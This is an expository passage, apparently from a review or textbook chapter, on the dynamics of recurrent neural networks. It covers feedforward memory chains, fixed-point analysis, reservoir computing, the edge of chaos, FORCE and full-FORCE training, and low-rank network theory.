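A brief pulse of size 1 into the first unit gives unit $k$ the activation $e^{-t}\,t^{k-1}/(k-1)!$, a bump that peaks at $t = k-1$. The sum of all the units' activations stays close to 1 until the bump reaches the end of the chain. With 100 units, the sum is still above 0.99 after 75 time units and about 0.49 after 100. If the input is continuous, this sum approximates the integral of the input over roughly the last 100 time units. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) demonstrated this mechanism in true feedforward chains and in recurrent networks that function like them, and showed that such networks can be tuned to integrate their inputs perfectly.

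The connection matrix of the chain has ones just below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so every eigenvalue is zero. The wiring need not look like a chain either. *Stabilizing patterns in time* describes the discrete-time version and a distributed form of it,

$$W = \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} v^{(k+1)}\,{v^{(k)}}^{\!\top},$$

where the $v^{(k)}$ are patterns across all the units, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Activity in pattern $k$ moves to pattern $k+1$ at the next step. The eigenvalues are still all zero, but almost every unit connects to every other and takes part in many steps. The simple chain fails if it loses a single unit, while the distributed form is more robust.

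Unlike an attractor network, this network has silence as its only resting state, so a stored value lasts only until it reaches the end of the chain. It also differs from a chaotic network because all its Lyapunov exponents are −1 and any two trajectories eventually meet. Over a limited time, though, a chain can look chaotic. If each connection has strength 1.1, a small difference between two copies grows about a thousandfold in the first 70 time units, roughly as it would if the largest Lyapunov exponent were 0.1, and then disappears when it reaches the end of the chain. Models fitted to recordings of a chain can also misclassify it as an attractor network.

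### What a fixed-point search finds

Sussillo and Barak's search would find a single fixed point in the chain, at the origin, where all 100 eigenvalues of the Jacobian equal −1. An analyst who read only the eigenvalues would conclude that a disturbance decays by a factor of $e$ in each time unit, leaving about $10^{-33}$ of it after 75 time units. At that time the readout still has more than 99 per cent of the pulse.

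The linearisation is not at fault here, because the chain is linear and the Jacobian describes it exactly. The mistake lies in summarising the Jacobian by its eigenvalues, because this matrix has only one eigenvector, the last unit of the chain. The remedy is to compute the linear response, which is the output at a time $t$ after a small pulse of input:

$$r(t) = w^\top e^{At}B,$$

where $A$ is the Jacobian, $B$ the input weights and $w$ the readout weights. For the chain, this formula gives the plateau near 1 and its fall around $t = 100$. It uses nothing beyond what the fixed-point analysis has already produced plus the input and output weights.

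Searching for fixed points has a deeper limitation in networks with echo states. If all starting states converge under a constant input, the network can have only one fixed point for that input, because a network started at a second one would stay there. This is true of every echo state network without output feedback, whether its readout recognises speech or predicts the weather, and training the readout does not move the fixed point. The fixed points therefore show how the network settles under a steady input but give no information about the task.

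When the input varies, the useful linearisation follows the trajectory. For the echo state network above, a small change in the input at step $s$ changes the output at step $t$ by

$$w^\top M(t)\,M(t-1)\cdots M(s+1)\,D(s)\,B,$$

where $D(s)$ holds the slopes of tanh at step $s$ and $M(t) = D(t)W$. These are the same products of Jacobians that define the Lyapunov exponents, but with the input and readout directions attached. They show which past inputs the present output depends on and how strongly. The result holds only for the input sequence around which the analyst computed it, and a different sequence moves the units to other parts of the tanh curve. A short description of the computation is available only if the responses are similar across the inputs that matter.

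### Three models of one memory

In an experiment from Ranulfo Romo's laboratory, monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, a few seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. They had to remember the first frequency through the delay. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex consistently fired more for high frequencies or more for low ones, but in most, the relation between firing and the stimulus changed as the delay went on.

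In *From fixed points to chaos* (2013), Omri Barak, David Sussillo and colleagues built three models of this task. The first was a carefully wired line attractor that stored the frequency as a position on the line. The second was a random chaotic network in which they trained only the readout. The third started as a random network, and they partly trained its recurrent and readout connections. The chaotic reservoir performed surprisingly well and matched some features of the recordings, although nobody had designed its units' responses. The partly trained network fitted the recordings better, but no model reproduced every feature. Barak and colleagues suggested that prefrontal circuits might start out random relative to a task, rely on a trained readout at first, and become more structured with practice.

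The result weakens the common inference that varied, changing responses reflect a specialised mechanism, since random wiring also produces them. Drover (2014), in *Timing over Tuning*, used the same kind of responses to argue that a fixed-point attractor does not hold the memory. Drover proposed another mechanism that holds the remembered value while firing rates vary and requires far less precise wiring than a line attractor.

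*Delay activity dynamics* (2018) analysed recordings from monkeys in four experiments to explain how the brain can remember an event and also track the time since it happened. A network resting at a fixed point has no record of elapsed time. A chaotic reservoir does, but its trajectory keeps turning into new directions, whereas the recorded trajectories were low-dimensional. These findings rule out both the simplest attractor models and purely random networks, and agree better with trained networks. This is stronger evidence than resemblance between single neurons, because the two ruled-out kinds of model make opposite predictions.

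Trained networks can combine both ways of remembering. Chaisangmongkon, Swaminathan and colleagues (2017) trained networks to judge whether two stimuli separated by a delay belonged to the same category. The networks' dynamics consisted of stable and slow states joined by "robust trajectory tunnels", and their activity resembled recordings from parietal and prefrontal cortex. A fixed-point search could find the states at either end of a tunnel, but the trajectory-based analysis is needed to find the path between them.

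Chaos in some directions does not necessarily disrupt the memory either. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, a set of simulated data for testing models of neural activity, includes a tanh network that starts near chaos and learns to report whether two cues match. Nearby trajectories diverge when the input is weak, but the network still responds correctly at the end because its readout is sensitive to only one direction. Trajectories can diverge in the others without affecting it.

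### Making a chaotic path repeatable

If the path of an undriven chaotic network after a stimulus depends on minute differences in its starting state, the same stimulus gives a different readout each time. Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, overcame this by training each recurrent unit to repeat its own earlier activity. They gave a random network of 800 units with $g = 1.8$ a 50-millisecond pulse, recorded the next two seconds of activity, and adjusted the recurrent weights until every unit reproduced its recording despite noise and different starting states. They updated the weights with the same fast algorithm as FORCE learning, which Sussillo and Abbott (2009) introduced in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks* to train chaotic networks.

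Across ten networks, training lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent after the trained pulse from 7.12 per second to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before training, a tiny difference in a network's state would grow by a factor of about 1.5 million over the two-second window, if nothing limited it. After training, it would grow by about 10 per cent. The exponent after a different, untrained pulse fell only from 7.29 to 3.05. After the window, eight of the networks returned to chaos and the other two entered limit cycles. Training had made one path stable for a limited time within a network that was still mostly chaotic.

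The stable path worked as a clock. In a network whose units had a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a readout could learn to produce a pulse after 5 seconds but not after 6. The delays were on average about five times as long as those from two comparison designs, one of them an echo state network with output feedback. Laje and Buonomano note that feedback does better when the target is periodic. Another network wrote the words "Chaos" and "Neuron" in cursive, and when a brief extra input disturbed it, it returned to the word within a few hundred milliseconds.

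It is harder to say why the path is stable. When Laje and Buonomano shuffled the trained weights among the existing connections, the stability disappeared, even though the distribution of weights stayed the same. A theory that depends only on the mean and variance of the weights therefore cannot explain the stability. They found some regularities, such as stronger weights between pairs of units connected in both directions, but said that nobody could yet explain why some trajectories in such networks are locally stable and others are not.

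### Chaos that helps for a moment

Chaos can also help computation if the readout acts early enough. Keup, Kühn and colleagues (2021), in *Transient Chaotic Dimensionality Expansion by Recurrent Networks*, studied networks of binary units that update at random times. They set the first 10 of 500 units to one of 50 patterns, with some noise, and trained a readout to identify the pattern from the whole network's later activity. Fifty patterns in ten dimensions are hard to separate with a weighted sum, but chaotic activity spreads them over more dimensions.

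Noisy versions of the same pattern spread too, and the readout works best when the patterns have spread and the noise has not caught up. Keup and colleagues derived a formula for the number of dimensions $d$ at time $t$:

$$d(t) = \left(\sqrt{d^*} - \big(\sqrt{d^*}-\sqrt{d(0)}\big)e^{-t/2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the average time between updates of a unit and $d^*$ is the dimension that the activity eventually fills. Suppose that $d^*$ is 200, the patterns start with 10 dimensions and the noise is almost zero. After 1.4 updates per unit, the patterns span about 75 dimensions and the noise about 50, which leaves a margin of 25. After four updates, the numbers are 160 and 150, and the advantage has nearly gone. In the limit of weak stimuli the best moment comes at $2\ln 2 \approx 1.4$ updates, almost regardless of coupling strength.

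Rate networks gain from chaos differently. An input immediately affects all units, so the dimension does not grow gradually. A readout can classify the patterns after a single step, but only with weights so large that readout noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 ruins the classification. Chaos then makes the classification more robust by amplifying the differences between patterns faster than those within them, but performance declines again once the noise has grown too. Keup and colleagues also built a rate network with the same average activity and autocorrelation as an on-off network, but with strong noise that suppressed chaos. The rate network's trajectories converged and it classified at chance level, so the chaos itself matters, not just these activity statistics.

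### Is the edge of chaos the best place to compute?

Many researchers have argued that recurrent networks compute best near the transition between stability and chaos. A very stable network quickly loses the traces of past inputs. In a strongly chaotic one, according to *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits*, activity persists, but minor details of inputs or starting states from the distant past swamp the useful information. Keup and colleagues acknowledge that rate networks near the transition balance separating different inputs against keeping similar ones together, and that this generally gives the best performance. The slow fluctuations just above the transition also help with long tasks.

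Moving the two-unit reservoir closer to the edge of stability makes it remember older inputs better and the two most recent inputs less well. If the factors ½ and −½ are replaced with 0.95 and −0.95, the network is only just stable. Its total memory of past inputs is still 2, but the best readouts now account for 19 per cent of the variance of each of the current and previous inputs, down from 94 per cent, and 15 per cent for each of the two before those, up from 6 per cent. Which network is better depends on the task.

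Long memory does not require the edge of chaos either. A feedforward chain of $N$ units remembers its input for about $N$ time units, even though every eigenvalue of its connection matrix is zero, which is as far from instability as possible. Networks can also perform well deep in the chaotic regime. Keup and colleagues obtained their results in rate networks at $g = 5.8$, and found the same transient benefit in LSTM and spiking networks. Their tasks were brief classifications of patterns set as starting states, so the results do not show that strong chaos suits a network that must follow a long stream of input.

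The edge of chaos also moves with the input, so a network with $g$ set close to 1 may be well inside the stable regime once it is driven. Starting near the edge is sensible for a random network when the task is unknown, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger general rule.

### What the reservoir explains

Advocates of reservoir computing often attribute its success to the reservoir's rich dynamics, from which a trained readout can construct the desired output. This account explains why training can succeed, and it yields predictions, such as a limit on how many past inputs a readout can recover or the time at which a chaotic network classifies best. Like the predictions of mean-field theory, these describe the whole class of networks, not how a particular network produces its output.

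In a reservoir without feedback, two readouts can compute different functions from the same states. Even a complete analysis of the recurrent dynamics could not distinguish these computations, because they differ only in their readout weights. But the weights cannot be interpreted without knowing the responses they combine. In the two-unit network, the weights 15/16 and −15/16 make sense only because subtracting one activation from the other cancels the current input.

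The computation can be explained by how the readout responds to past inputs. For a linear network, this response is a list of numbers, one for each delay, which can be short even if the reservoir has thousands of chaotic-looking units. For a nonlinear network, the list also needs terms for products of inputs. With a memory of 20 steps, there are 210 possible pairs and 1,540 triples, counting those that repeat an input. If the task depends on only a few of these products, the list relates the output to the inputs without coordinates for the network's state, but if it depends on hundreds, the list may be longer than the readout weights it was meant to explain.

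## Training chaotic networks with FORCE and analysing the result

Training the readout of a reservoir without feedback does not change its recurrent dynamics. FORCE, which Sussillo and Abbott named for "first-order reduced and controlled error", feeds the output back into the network, so changing the readout weights also changes the dynamics. In the basic form of FORCE, the connections among the units keep their initial random values during training, but the trained network can still produce a steady rhythm or hold a memory.

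### The loop and the learning rule

The network is the rate network with one extra term:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + J\,r + u\,z(t), \qquad r = \tanh(x), \qquad z = w^\top r.$$

$J$ holds the random weights, usually with $g = 1.5$. The output $z$ reaches every unit through $u$, a set of fixed random weights between −1 and 1. Training changes only the readout weights $w$ to make $z(t)$ follow a target $f(t)$, usually without any other input.

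The feedback loop makes this harder than training an ordinary reservoir. The immediate effect of a change in $w$ on the output is easy to calculate, but the new output then feeds back and alters the activity, so a correction that helps now may push the output off target later. Echo state networks with output feedback avoid this problem by feeding back the target during training. Sussillo and Abbott feed back the real output, but they correct the weights quickly enough to keep it close to the target.

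The corrections come at short intervals $\Delta t$, and each one has an error before it and an error after it:

$$e_-(t) = w(t-\Delta t)^\top r(t) - f(t), \qquad e_+(t) = w(t)^\top r(t) - f(t).$$

Ordinary training starts with large errors and slowly reduces them. In FORCE learning, the errors before and after each weight update, $e_-$ and $e_+$, are both small from the first correction onwards. Training instead reduces the amount of correction needed to keep them small. Once $e_+/e_-$ has risen to 1, the updates no longer change the error, and one can freeze the weights.

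Several rules would work. Sussillo and Abbott mainly use recursive least squares:

$$w(t) = w(t-\Delta t) - e_-(t)\,P(t)\,r(t),$$

$$P(t) = P(t-\Delta t) - \frac{P(t-\Delta t)\,r(t)\,r(t)^\top P(t-\Delta t)}{1 + r(t)^\top P(t-\Delta t)\,r(t)}, \qquad P(0) = \frac{I}{\alpha}.$$

$P$ is an $N \times N$ matrix that estimates the inverse of the correlation matrix of the firing rates, and $\alpha$ is a constant, typically between 1 and 100. Putting the first equation into the definition of $e_+$ gives

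$$e_+(t) = e_-(t)\left(1 - r^\top P\,r\right),$$

where $r^\top P\,r$ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0. If the readout weights start at zero, the first correction leaves an error of $-\alpha f/(\alpha + r^\top r)$. The sum $r^\top r$ runs over all units, so it is large. With 1,000 units, a mean squared rate of 0.3 and $\alpha = 1$, the error drops at once to 1/301 of its initial size. The output then has only the short time $\Delta t$ to drift before the next correction, so the errors stay small.

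The matrix $P$ also gives each direction of activity its own learning rate. Along a principal component with variance $\lambda$, the rate after $M$ corrections is $1/(M\lambda + \alpha)$. After 100 corrections with $\alpha = 1$, a component with variance 1 has a learning rate of about 0.01, while one with variance 0.0001 still has a rate of 0.99. The readout weights therefore settle early along the directions in which the activity varies most, while the weights along the other directions continue to change and keep the output on target.

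### How the feedback suppresses chaos

A feedback signal that stays close to $f$ acts on the units much as an external input $f$ would. Rajan and colleagues showed that such an input can suppress chaos if it is strong enough, and that the strength needed depends on its frequency. Activity therefore becomes regular almost as soon as learning begins, so the search for fixed weights takes place in a network that is no longer chaotic. One of Sussillo and Abbott's networks learned a triangle wave in four cycles. Training typically converged in about 1,000 time constants, or 10 seconds for units with a 10-millisecond time constant.

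If the target's amplitude is too small, the units stay chaotic even during training, and the algorithm never finds weights that can stay fixed. Sussillo and Abbott demonstrated this failure with a low-amplitude sine wave. Adding a constant to the target can solve the problem, presumably because constant feedback pushes the units towards saturation, where they pass on less of any disturbance. The minimum amplitude needed also rises with $g$, so a target that works in one network can be too weak for a more strongly coupled one.

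Qian and Fiete (2024), in *Fundamental performance bounds on time-series generation using reservoir computing*, worked out roughly how large the target must be. Suppose that the target is $A\sin\omega t$, that every unit receives the feedback with weight 1, and that one ignores the fluctuations caused by the random connections. Each activation is then a sine wave $h(t)$ with amplitude $A/\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$, where time is in units of the time constant. A small disturbance $\delta$ in the most unstable direction obeys

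$$\frac{d\ln\delta}{dt} = -1 + g\left(1 - \tanh^2 h(t)\right).$$

The disturbance grows while $h$ passes through zero, where tanh is steep, and shrinks near the peaks. The wave is stable if the shrinkage outweighs the growth over a full cycle. At $g = 1.5$, this requires $h$ to swing beyond about ±1, so a very slow wave needs an amplitude just above 1, but a wave with a period of two time constants needs about 3.3.

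These values do not carry over directly to Qian and Fiete's simulations, in which the feedback weights were random numbers between −1 and 1. But the boundary between success and failure had the predicted shape. The required amplitude was inversely proportional to the period for short periods and levelled off for long ones. The boundary was the same for FORCE, echo-state training and a version of FORCE that gradually discounts old data. For targets beyond it, the output followed the target while the weights were changing but drifted away once they were fixed. Some targets inside the stable region also failed, because the algorithm never brought the network close enough to the right orbit. These failures were most common with echo-state training and least common with the version of FORCE that discounts old data.

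In networks where strong inhibition balances excitation, feedback can also fail if all units receive the same signal, because the inhibition cancels most of it. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) found that a common input must be much stronger than independent inputs to suppress chaos in such networks, and that FORCE-type training has limited success with weaker signals.

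### Why start from chaos?

Sussillo and Abbott trained networks of 1,000 units with different values of $g$ to produce a sum of four sine waves. Learning converged for $g$ between 0.75 and 1.56. Above 1.56, the feedback could no longer suppress the chaos. Within the range that converged, networks with a higher $g$ learned in far fewer cycles and made smaller errors. Their readout weights were also smaller. Large weights usually mean that the output depends on big positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, which makes it sensitive to noise.

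They concluded that the best $g$ lies just below the point where suppression fails. Qian and Fiete, who used sine waves with a period of 30 time constants, found the best results near $g = 1$. The two findings are consistent if the point where suppression fails depends on the target, as the stability calculation implies, so neither value is a general recommendation.

The advantage of chaos may also be specific to training that leaves the recurrent weights fixed. Kim and Chow (2018), in *Learning recurrent dynamics in spiking networks*, used recursive least squares to train all the recurrent connections of networks of spiking neurons. Their networks learned regardless of their initial dynamics, even when they started with no connections, as long as a brief stimulus made some neurons active. A readout can only combine the activity that the random connections produce, so it benefits from varied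 activity, whereas training the connections can create that variety.

The small errors that FORCE feeds back during training also help make the network stable afterwards. Sussillo and Abbott trained networks while feeding back mixtures of the target and the network's own output. Most networks were stable after training only if the target made up less than 15 per cent of the mixture, and the error was smallest when the feedback contained none of the target. When they fed back only the target, as in echo-state training, the output typically matched the target for a short time after training and then diverged from it. Training with perfect feedback gives no information about how the network responds to imperfect feedback. Adding noise to the target feedback helped in about half of the trials, but the errors were larger than with FORCE.

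### Eight components and fifty directions

After training a network of 1,000 units on the four-sine target, Sussillo and Abbott applied principal component analysis to its activity. The first eight components were enough to reconstruct the output accurately. When they repeated the training from five different sets of initial readout weights, the projections of $w$ onto roughly the first 50 components reached the same values every time, while the rest depended on the initial weights. Along component 80, for example, all five runs ended with different weights, yet all five networks produced the target.

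Eight dimensions approximate the output, training fixes about 50, and the attractor is a closed loop of dimension 1 if the output repeats exactly. Stability partly explains the gap between eight and 50. A reconstruction from recorded activity only has to match the output, whereas the real output feeds back into the network and must correct small deviations. DePasquale, Cueva and colleagues (2017) argue in *full-FORCE* that the fluctuations hardest to stabilise lie along the components with the least variance. An analyst who keeps only the leading components can therefore explain the shape of the output but miss what keeps it stable.

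Because the weights are free in the other 950 directions, they are a poor guide to a trained network's mechanism. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2018), in *A geometrical analysis of global stability in trained feedback networks*, found that FORCE often converges so quickly that much of the random initial readout remains. When the initial readout was large, this remainder made the eigenvalues of the connection matrix vary greatly from run to run but hardly affected the states in which the output settled. More generally, Al Mubasher and Awad report that networks trained on the same task have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. This does not hold for every task, since the fixed points of the intent-classification networks described earlier varied.

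### The three-bit memory

The three-bit memory network of Sussillo and Barak is the best-known FORCE-trained network with a fixed-point explanation. It has 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two, so the network needs eight memory states.

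Sussillo and Barak ran their speed-minimising search from 600 states recorded during transitions between memories and found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable and correspond to the memories. Another 16 are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. Each saddle's unstable direction leads to a different memory on each side, so the saddles mark the boundaries between memories.

They tested this on the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). As they increased the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle and eventually crossed over to the new memory. This is good evidence because it comes from changing the network's input, not just from plotting its fixed points, but it covers only one transition.

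If the outputs are the coordinates, the memories are the corners of a cube, and 12 pairs of corners differ by one bit. Sixteen saddles are therefore more than the task requires, and some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. The last two fixed points each have four unstable directions. Trajectories leaving them appear to connect three memories, and Sussillo and Barak found no obvious use for them.

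A random network of this size can have an astronomical number of fixed points, so a list of 26 needs an explanation. The three outputs feed back into the network, and substituting them into its equations turns the connection matrix $J$ into

$$J + U\,W,$$

where the three columns of $U$ are the feedback weights and the three rows of $W$ are the readout weights. The added matrix has rank three. The rank depends on the number of outputs: in *One step back, two steps forward* (2018), a memory task with one output changed the connections by a matrix of rank one, and a task that required both a sine and a cosine by one of rank two.

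Now hold the feedback at constant values $z = (z_1, z_2, z_3)$, and suppose that the network settles into a single state $x(z)$. This state is a fixed point of the complete network exactly when its own outputs equal the values fed back:

$$W\tanh(x(z)) = z.$$

These are three equations with three unknowns, however many units the network has. The random connections still determine $x(z)$, but one can find the solutions without interpreting each connection. This helps because, as Sussillo and Abbott point out, it would be extremely difficult to work out how such a network functions from its random connections.

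*Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rivkind and Barak, 2015) gives a similar account of the motion near fixed points. It considers a network with one output that must be able to hold any of $M$ constant values. Close to each value, the output obeys a linear differential equation of order $M$, even though the units' activity remains high-dimensional. The output can also recover from a disturbance much faster than the units do. At the edge of chaos, the units take infinitely long to settle, while the output of a tanh network still settles in a finite time. A low-dimensional model of such a network can therefore describe the output correctly while leaving out most of the activity.

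### What the list leaves out

The list of 26 fixed points is incomplete. With the inputs off, the memory network's equations have no constant terms, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so reversing every sign in a fixed point gives another fixed point. Fixed points therefore come in pairs, except for the silent state, which the reversal leaves unchanged. A complete list would contain an odd number, so the search must have missed either the silent state or one member of a pair.

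This omission does not affect the explanation of normal operation, because the search started from states that the network visits during the task. But the argument from three equations can break down when all three outputs are near zero, where the feedback is weak. If $g$ is above 1, the network with its feedback held at zero is chaotic and does not settle into a single state $x(z)$, so many more fixed points could exist in this region.

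Sussillo and Abbott also say that chaotic trajectories may remain in a trained network. In one of their examples, a network produced a sequence once and then returned to chaos. Kim and Chow extended Laje and Buonomano's method to a spiking network and got the same result. Deleting a single spike made little difference inside the trained time window, but outside it the network's activity quickly diverged from that of a copy with no spike deleted.

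A network may hold a stable memory only if it starts from certain states. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic trained networks of 600 units with FORCE to hold a constant output. For large targets, many had a second stable state with an output of the opposite sign. In networks trained by ordinary least squares with strong random connections, some targets were stable only if the network started almost exactly in the state used for training. In all these cases, the Jacobian at the target would show a stable fixed point.

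Stability also depends on the units' response function. Rivkind and Barak proved that a network trained by least squares to hold one constant output is always stable if its units use tanh, and always unstable if each unit's output is zero below a positive threshold and proportional to the excess above it. They suggest that FORCE can stabilise some targets that least squares cannot by using readout directions that their theory treats as irrelevant.

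Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic tested how much the particular random connections matter by replacing them with noise of the right strength and keeping only the part of the readout that lies along the feedback and input weights. This crude theory predicted most of the outcomes, including when a second stable state would appear. When the random connections were strong and the feedback and input weights were parallel, however, FORCE often found stable solutions that the theory ruled out, because the readout had adapted to the specific random connections. An explanation based on the trained feedback alone is therefore good for weakly coupled networks, but less reliable near the chaotic regime where FORCE works best.

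### Targets that do not settle

FORCE can also train a network to be chaotic. Sussillo and Abbott used one variable of the Lorenz system as the target. The output followed it for a while and then diverged, but it still looked like a Lorenz trajectory. Exact agreement cannot last because the Lorenz system is chaotic, so the network should be judged by whether it has the same attractor. Searching for stable fixed points cannot establish this. The Lorenz system has three fixed points, all unstable, and two of them lie in the holes of its butterfly-shaped attractor. The training data never enter those holes, so the trained network may not have matching fixed points.

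Nicola and Clopath (2016), in *Supervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with FORCE Training*, trained a network of 5,000 spiking neurons on the Lorenz system for 45 seconds of simulated time. They compared its attractor with the original by measuring how far the distribution of each of the three variables differed. The errors were 0.52, 0.38 and 0.30, compared with 0.27, 0.30 and 0.24 for a network of rate units. Both networks also reproduced the Lorenz system's characteristic relation between successive peaks, though the rate network did so better.

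Nicola and Clopath's musical example shows how the number of feedback signals can grow with the task. A network with five outputs, one for each note, learned the first bar of "Ode to Joy" with 82 per cent accuracy. Its mistakes came mainly after repeated notes, perhaps because the feedback is the same both times and the network has to keep track of its position by other means. When they added 16 outputs that pulsed one after another, like a clock, the network learned faster and more accurately, but the trained part of its connections had a rank of up to 21 instead of 5. With 64 clock signals, a network learned four bars without an error in the sequence of notes. A high rank does not always make a network hard to explain, since this clock takes up 64 dimensions but is easy to describe in words.

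### Training every connection

Full-FORCE changes all the recurrent connections, so the argument from three equations no longer applies. It uses a random network as a teacher, which receives the target as an input strong enough to suppress its chaos. The network being trained doesn't receive the target, so recursive least squares adjusts its connections until the recurrent input to each unit matches the combined recurrent and target input to the corresponding teacher unit.

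A perfect match would give the same matrix as FORCE, $J + uw^\top$. In practice, tiny mismatches along low-variance components make the connections very different. DePasquale and colleagues compared the two methods on a task with an oscillation that speeds up and slows down. FORCE needed 400 units and full-FORCE only 200. FORCE left most eigenvalues of the matrix within the original circle of radius 1.5, while full-FORCE drew them into a smaller area, removing unstable directions that the task did not need. Networks trained with full-FORCE became gradually less accurate as they got smaller, whereas those trained with FORCE tended to work well or fail completely.

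The teacher can also receive "hints", extra signals useful for the task. In one test, networks had to compare two pulses separated by a delay, and the hint was a constant equal to the size of the first pulse. This pushed the trained network towards a separate fixed point for each size and raised accuracy from 71 to 95 per cent. On a wider range of delays than in training, the network trained with the hint scored 94 per cent, and the one trained without it scored 53 per cent, just above chance. Because the designer chose the fixed points in advance, finding them shows that training succeeded, but it doesn't show what solution the network would have found on its own.

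Kim and Chow gave each neuron its own target, such as a sine wave of random frequency, a chaotic signal or noise. The networks learned all of these, provided the targets changed slowly enough and differed enough from one another. Training failed when too many neurons had the same target, because the connections build each neuron's input by combining the activity of other neurons, and that activity then had too few dimensions.

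## How training changes the dimension of activity

Most of the chaotic networks described so far had random recurrent connections that training either left alone or, with FORCE, brought under control. A defender of low-dimensional explanations could therefore reply that only untrained networks are chaotic and high-dimensional. On this view, a random network's activity fills many dimensions because its connections are unorganised. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the error, compresses the activity into only the dimensions the task needs. The directions with the most variance would then carry out the computation, and describing the activity along them would explain the network.

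How much training can reduce the dimension of activity depends on the strength of the initial connections. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units whose initial weight matrix had a largest eigenvalue of magnitude 1, near the onset of chaos. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95 per cent of the variance in activity throughout training, and the activity was already low-dimensional before training began. Training therefore had little room to reduce the dimension, so low-dimensional activity in a trained network does not show that training produced it.

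### Networks built from a few patterns

The conclusion of the argument is easiest to defend for low-rank networks. In the simplest version, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic set the weights to

$$J_{ij} = g\,\chi_{ij} + \frac{m_i\,n_j}{N},$$

where the $\chi_{ij}$ are random with variance $1/N$, and $m$ and $n$ are two fixed patterns across the units. The second term is a single feedback loop like the one in FORCE, with $n_j/N$ as the readout weights and $m_i$ as the feedback weights.

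Without the random part or any input, activity outside the pattern $m$ decays, which leaves a state $x_i = \kappa m_i$ with one variable:

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\tanh(\kappa m_j).$$

Suppose that the entries of $m$ and $n$ are Gaussian with mean zero, that those of $m$ have variance 1, and that $s = \frac1N\sum_j m_j n_j$ measures how much the two patterns overlap. In a large network the equation becomes

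$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = \kappa\left(-1 + s\,\langle 1-\tanh^2 x\rangle\right),$$

where the angle brackets denote the average slope of tanh over the units, which falls below 1 as they saturate. If $s$ is below 1, $\kappa$ decays to zero. If $s = 2$, it grows until the average slope has dropped to one half, which happens at $\kappa = \pm1.34$. The network then has two stable states with an unstable silent state between them, much like the two mutually inhibiting units of the first section.

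The random connections add a Gaussian deviation to each activation, as in mean-field theory. At a fixed point with $\kappa \neq 0$, the total variance $\Delta$ of the activations obeys

$$\Delta = \kappa^2 + g^2\langle\tanh^2 x\rangle, \qquad 1 = s\,\langle 1-\tanh^2 x\rangle.$$

The second equation determines $\Delta$ from $s$ alone. For $s=2$ it gives $\langle\tanh^2x\rangle = \tfrac12$ and $\Delta = 1.79$, and the first equation then gives $\kappa^2 = 1.79 - g^2/2$. The random connections therefore reduce $\kappa$ from 1.34 at $g=0$ to 1.13 at $g=1$. The fixed point stays stable until $g \approx 1.65$, above which $g^2$ times the average squared slope exceeds 1. Without the loop, chaos would begin at $g=1$. The structured activity delays it by pushing units towards saturation, where their slope is smaller.

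Beyond that point, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that activity fluctuates chaotically around an average pattern along $m$. The variable $\kappa$ still describes the average correctly, but the fluctuations occupy many other directions. A readout that sums over many units averages out most of the fluctuations, and its error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

An external input pattern $I$ adds one dimension, so the average activity lies in the plane of $m$ and $I$. To make a network respond to one stimulus and ignore another, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic set $n$ equal to the first stimulus and $m$ equal to the readout weights. The first stimulus then drives $\kappa$, which drives the output. The second stimulus has almost no overlap with $n$, so $\kappa$ stays near zero. With $r$ such loops and one input pattern, the average activity has at most $r+1$ dimensions. *Linking connectivity* also gives a test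 of whether recurrent connections generate low-dimensional activity or input imposes it. Units with large weights in the leading principal components should have stronger connections with each other than average if recurrent connections generate the activity, but not if input imposes it.

Low rank limits the number of variables in a network's dynamics, but not how those variables can evolve. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) shows that a network of rank $R$ can approximate any dynamical system with $R$ variables if its units fall into enough populations with different connection statistics. With $R=3$, this includes chaotic systems such as Lorenz's.

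These calculations assume that the designer knows the patterns and that they are independent of the random part, which training does not guarantee. Ordinary training still produces a similar structure. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, found that gradient descent changed the connections by low-rank matrices, although the algorithm did not require it. In a linear network with a simplified task, they traced the low rank to the low dimension of the task.

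### Why gradient descent compresses activity

Another explanation is the way gradient descent changes weights. Each update is a sum over trials and moments, and each term multiplies an error signal at the receiving units by the firing rates of the sending units. The update can therefore change the network's dynamics only at states whose firing rates overlap with those that occurred during training. If the rates during training span few dimensions, the weight changes do too.

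Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, made this precise by writing the change in all the network's trajectories after one training step as

$$\delta z = -\,\mathcal{P}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{P}^{*}\,(\text{error}).$$

The operator $\mathcal{P}^*$ carries the errors backwards in time, $\mathcal{K}$ converts them into weight changes and the resulting change in velocity, and $\mathcal{P}$ carries that change forward along the trajectory. $\mathcal{P}$ acts on very many dimensions, but every correction must first pass through $\mathcal{K}$, which is a bottleneck. For the rate network, the effective rank of $\mathcal{K}$ cannot exceed the dimension of the inputs plus that of the firing rates, and in the experiments it was only about 7 even at $g=3$.

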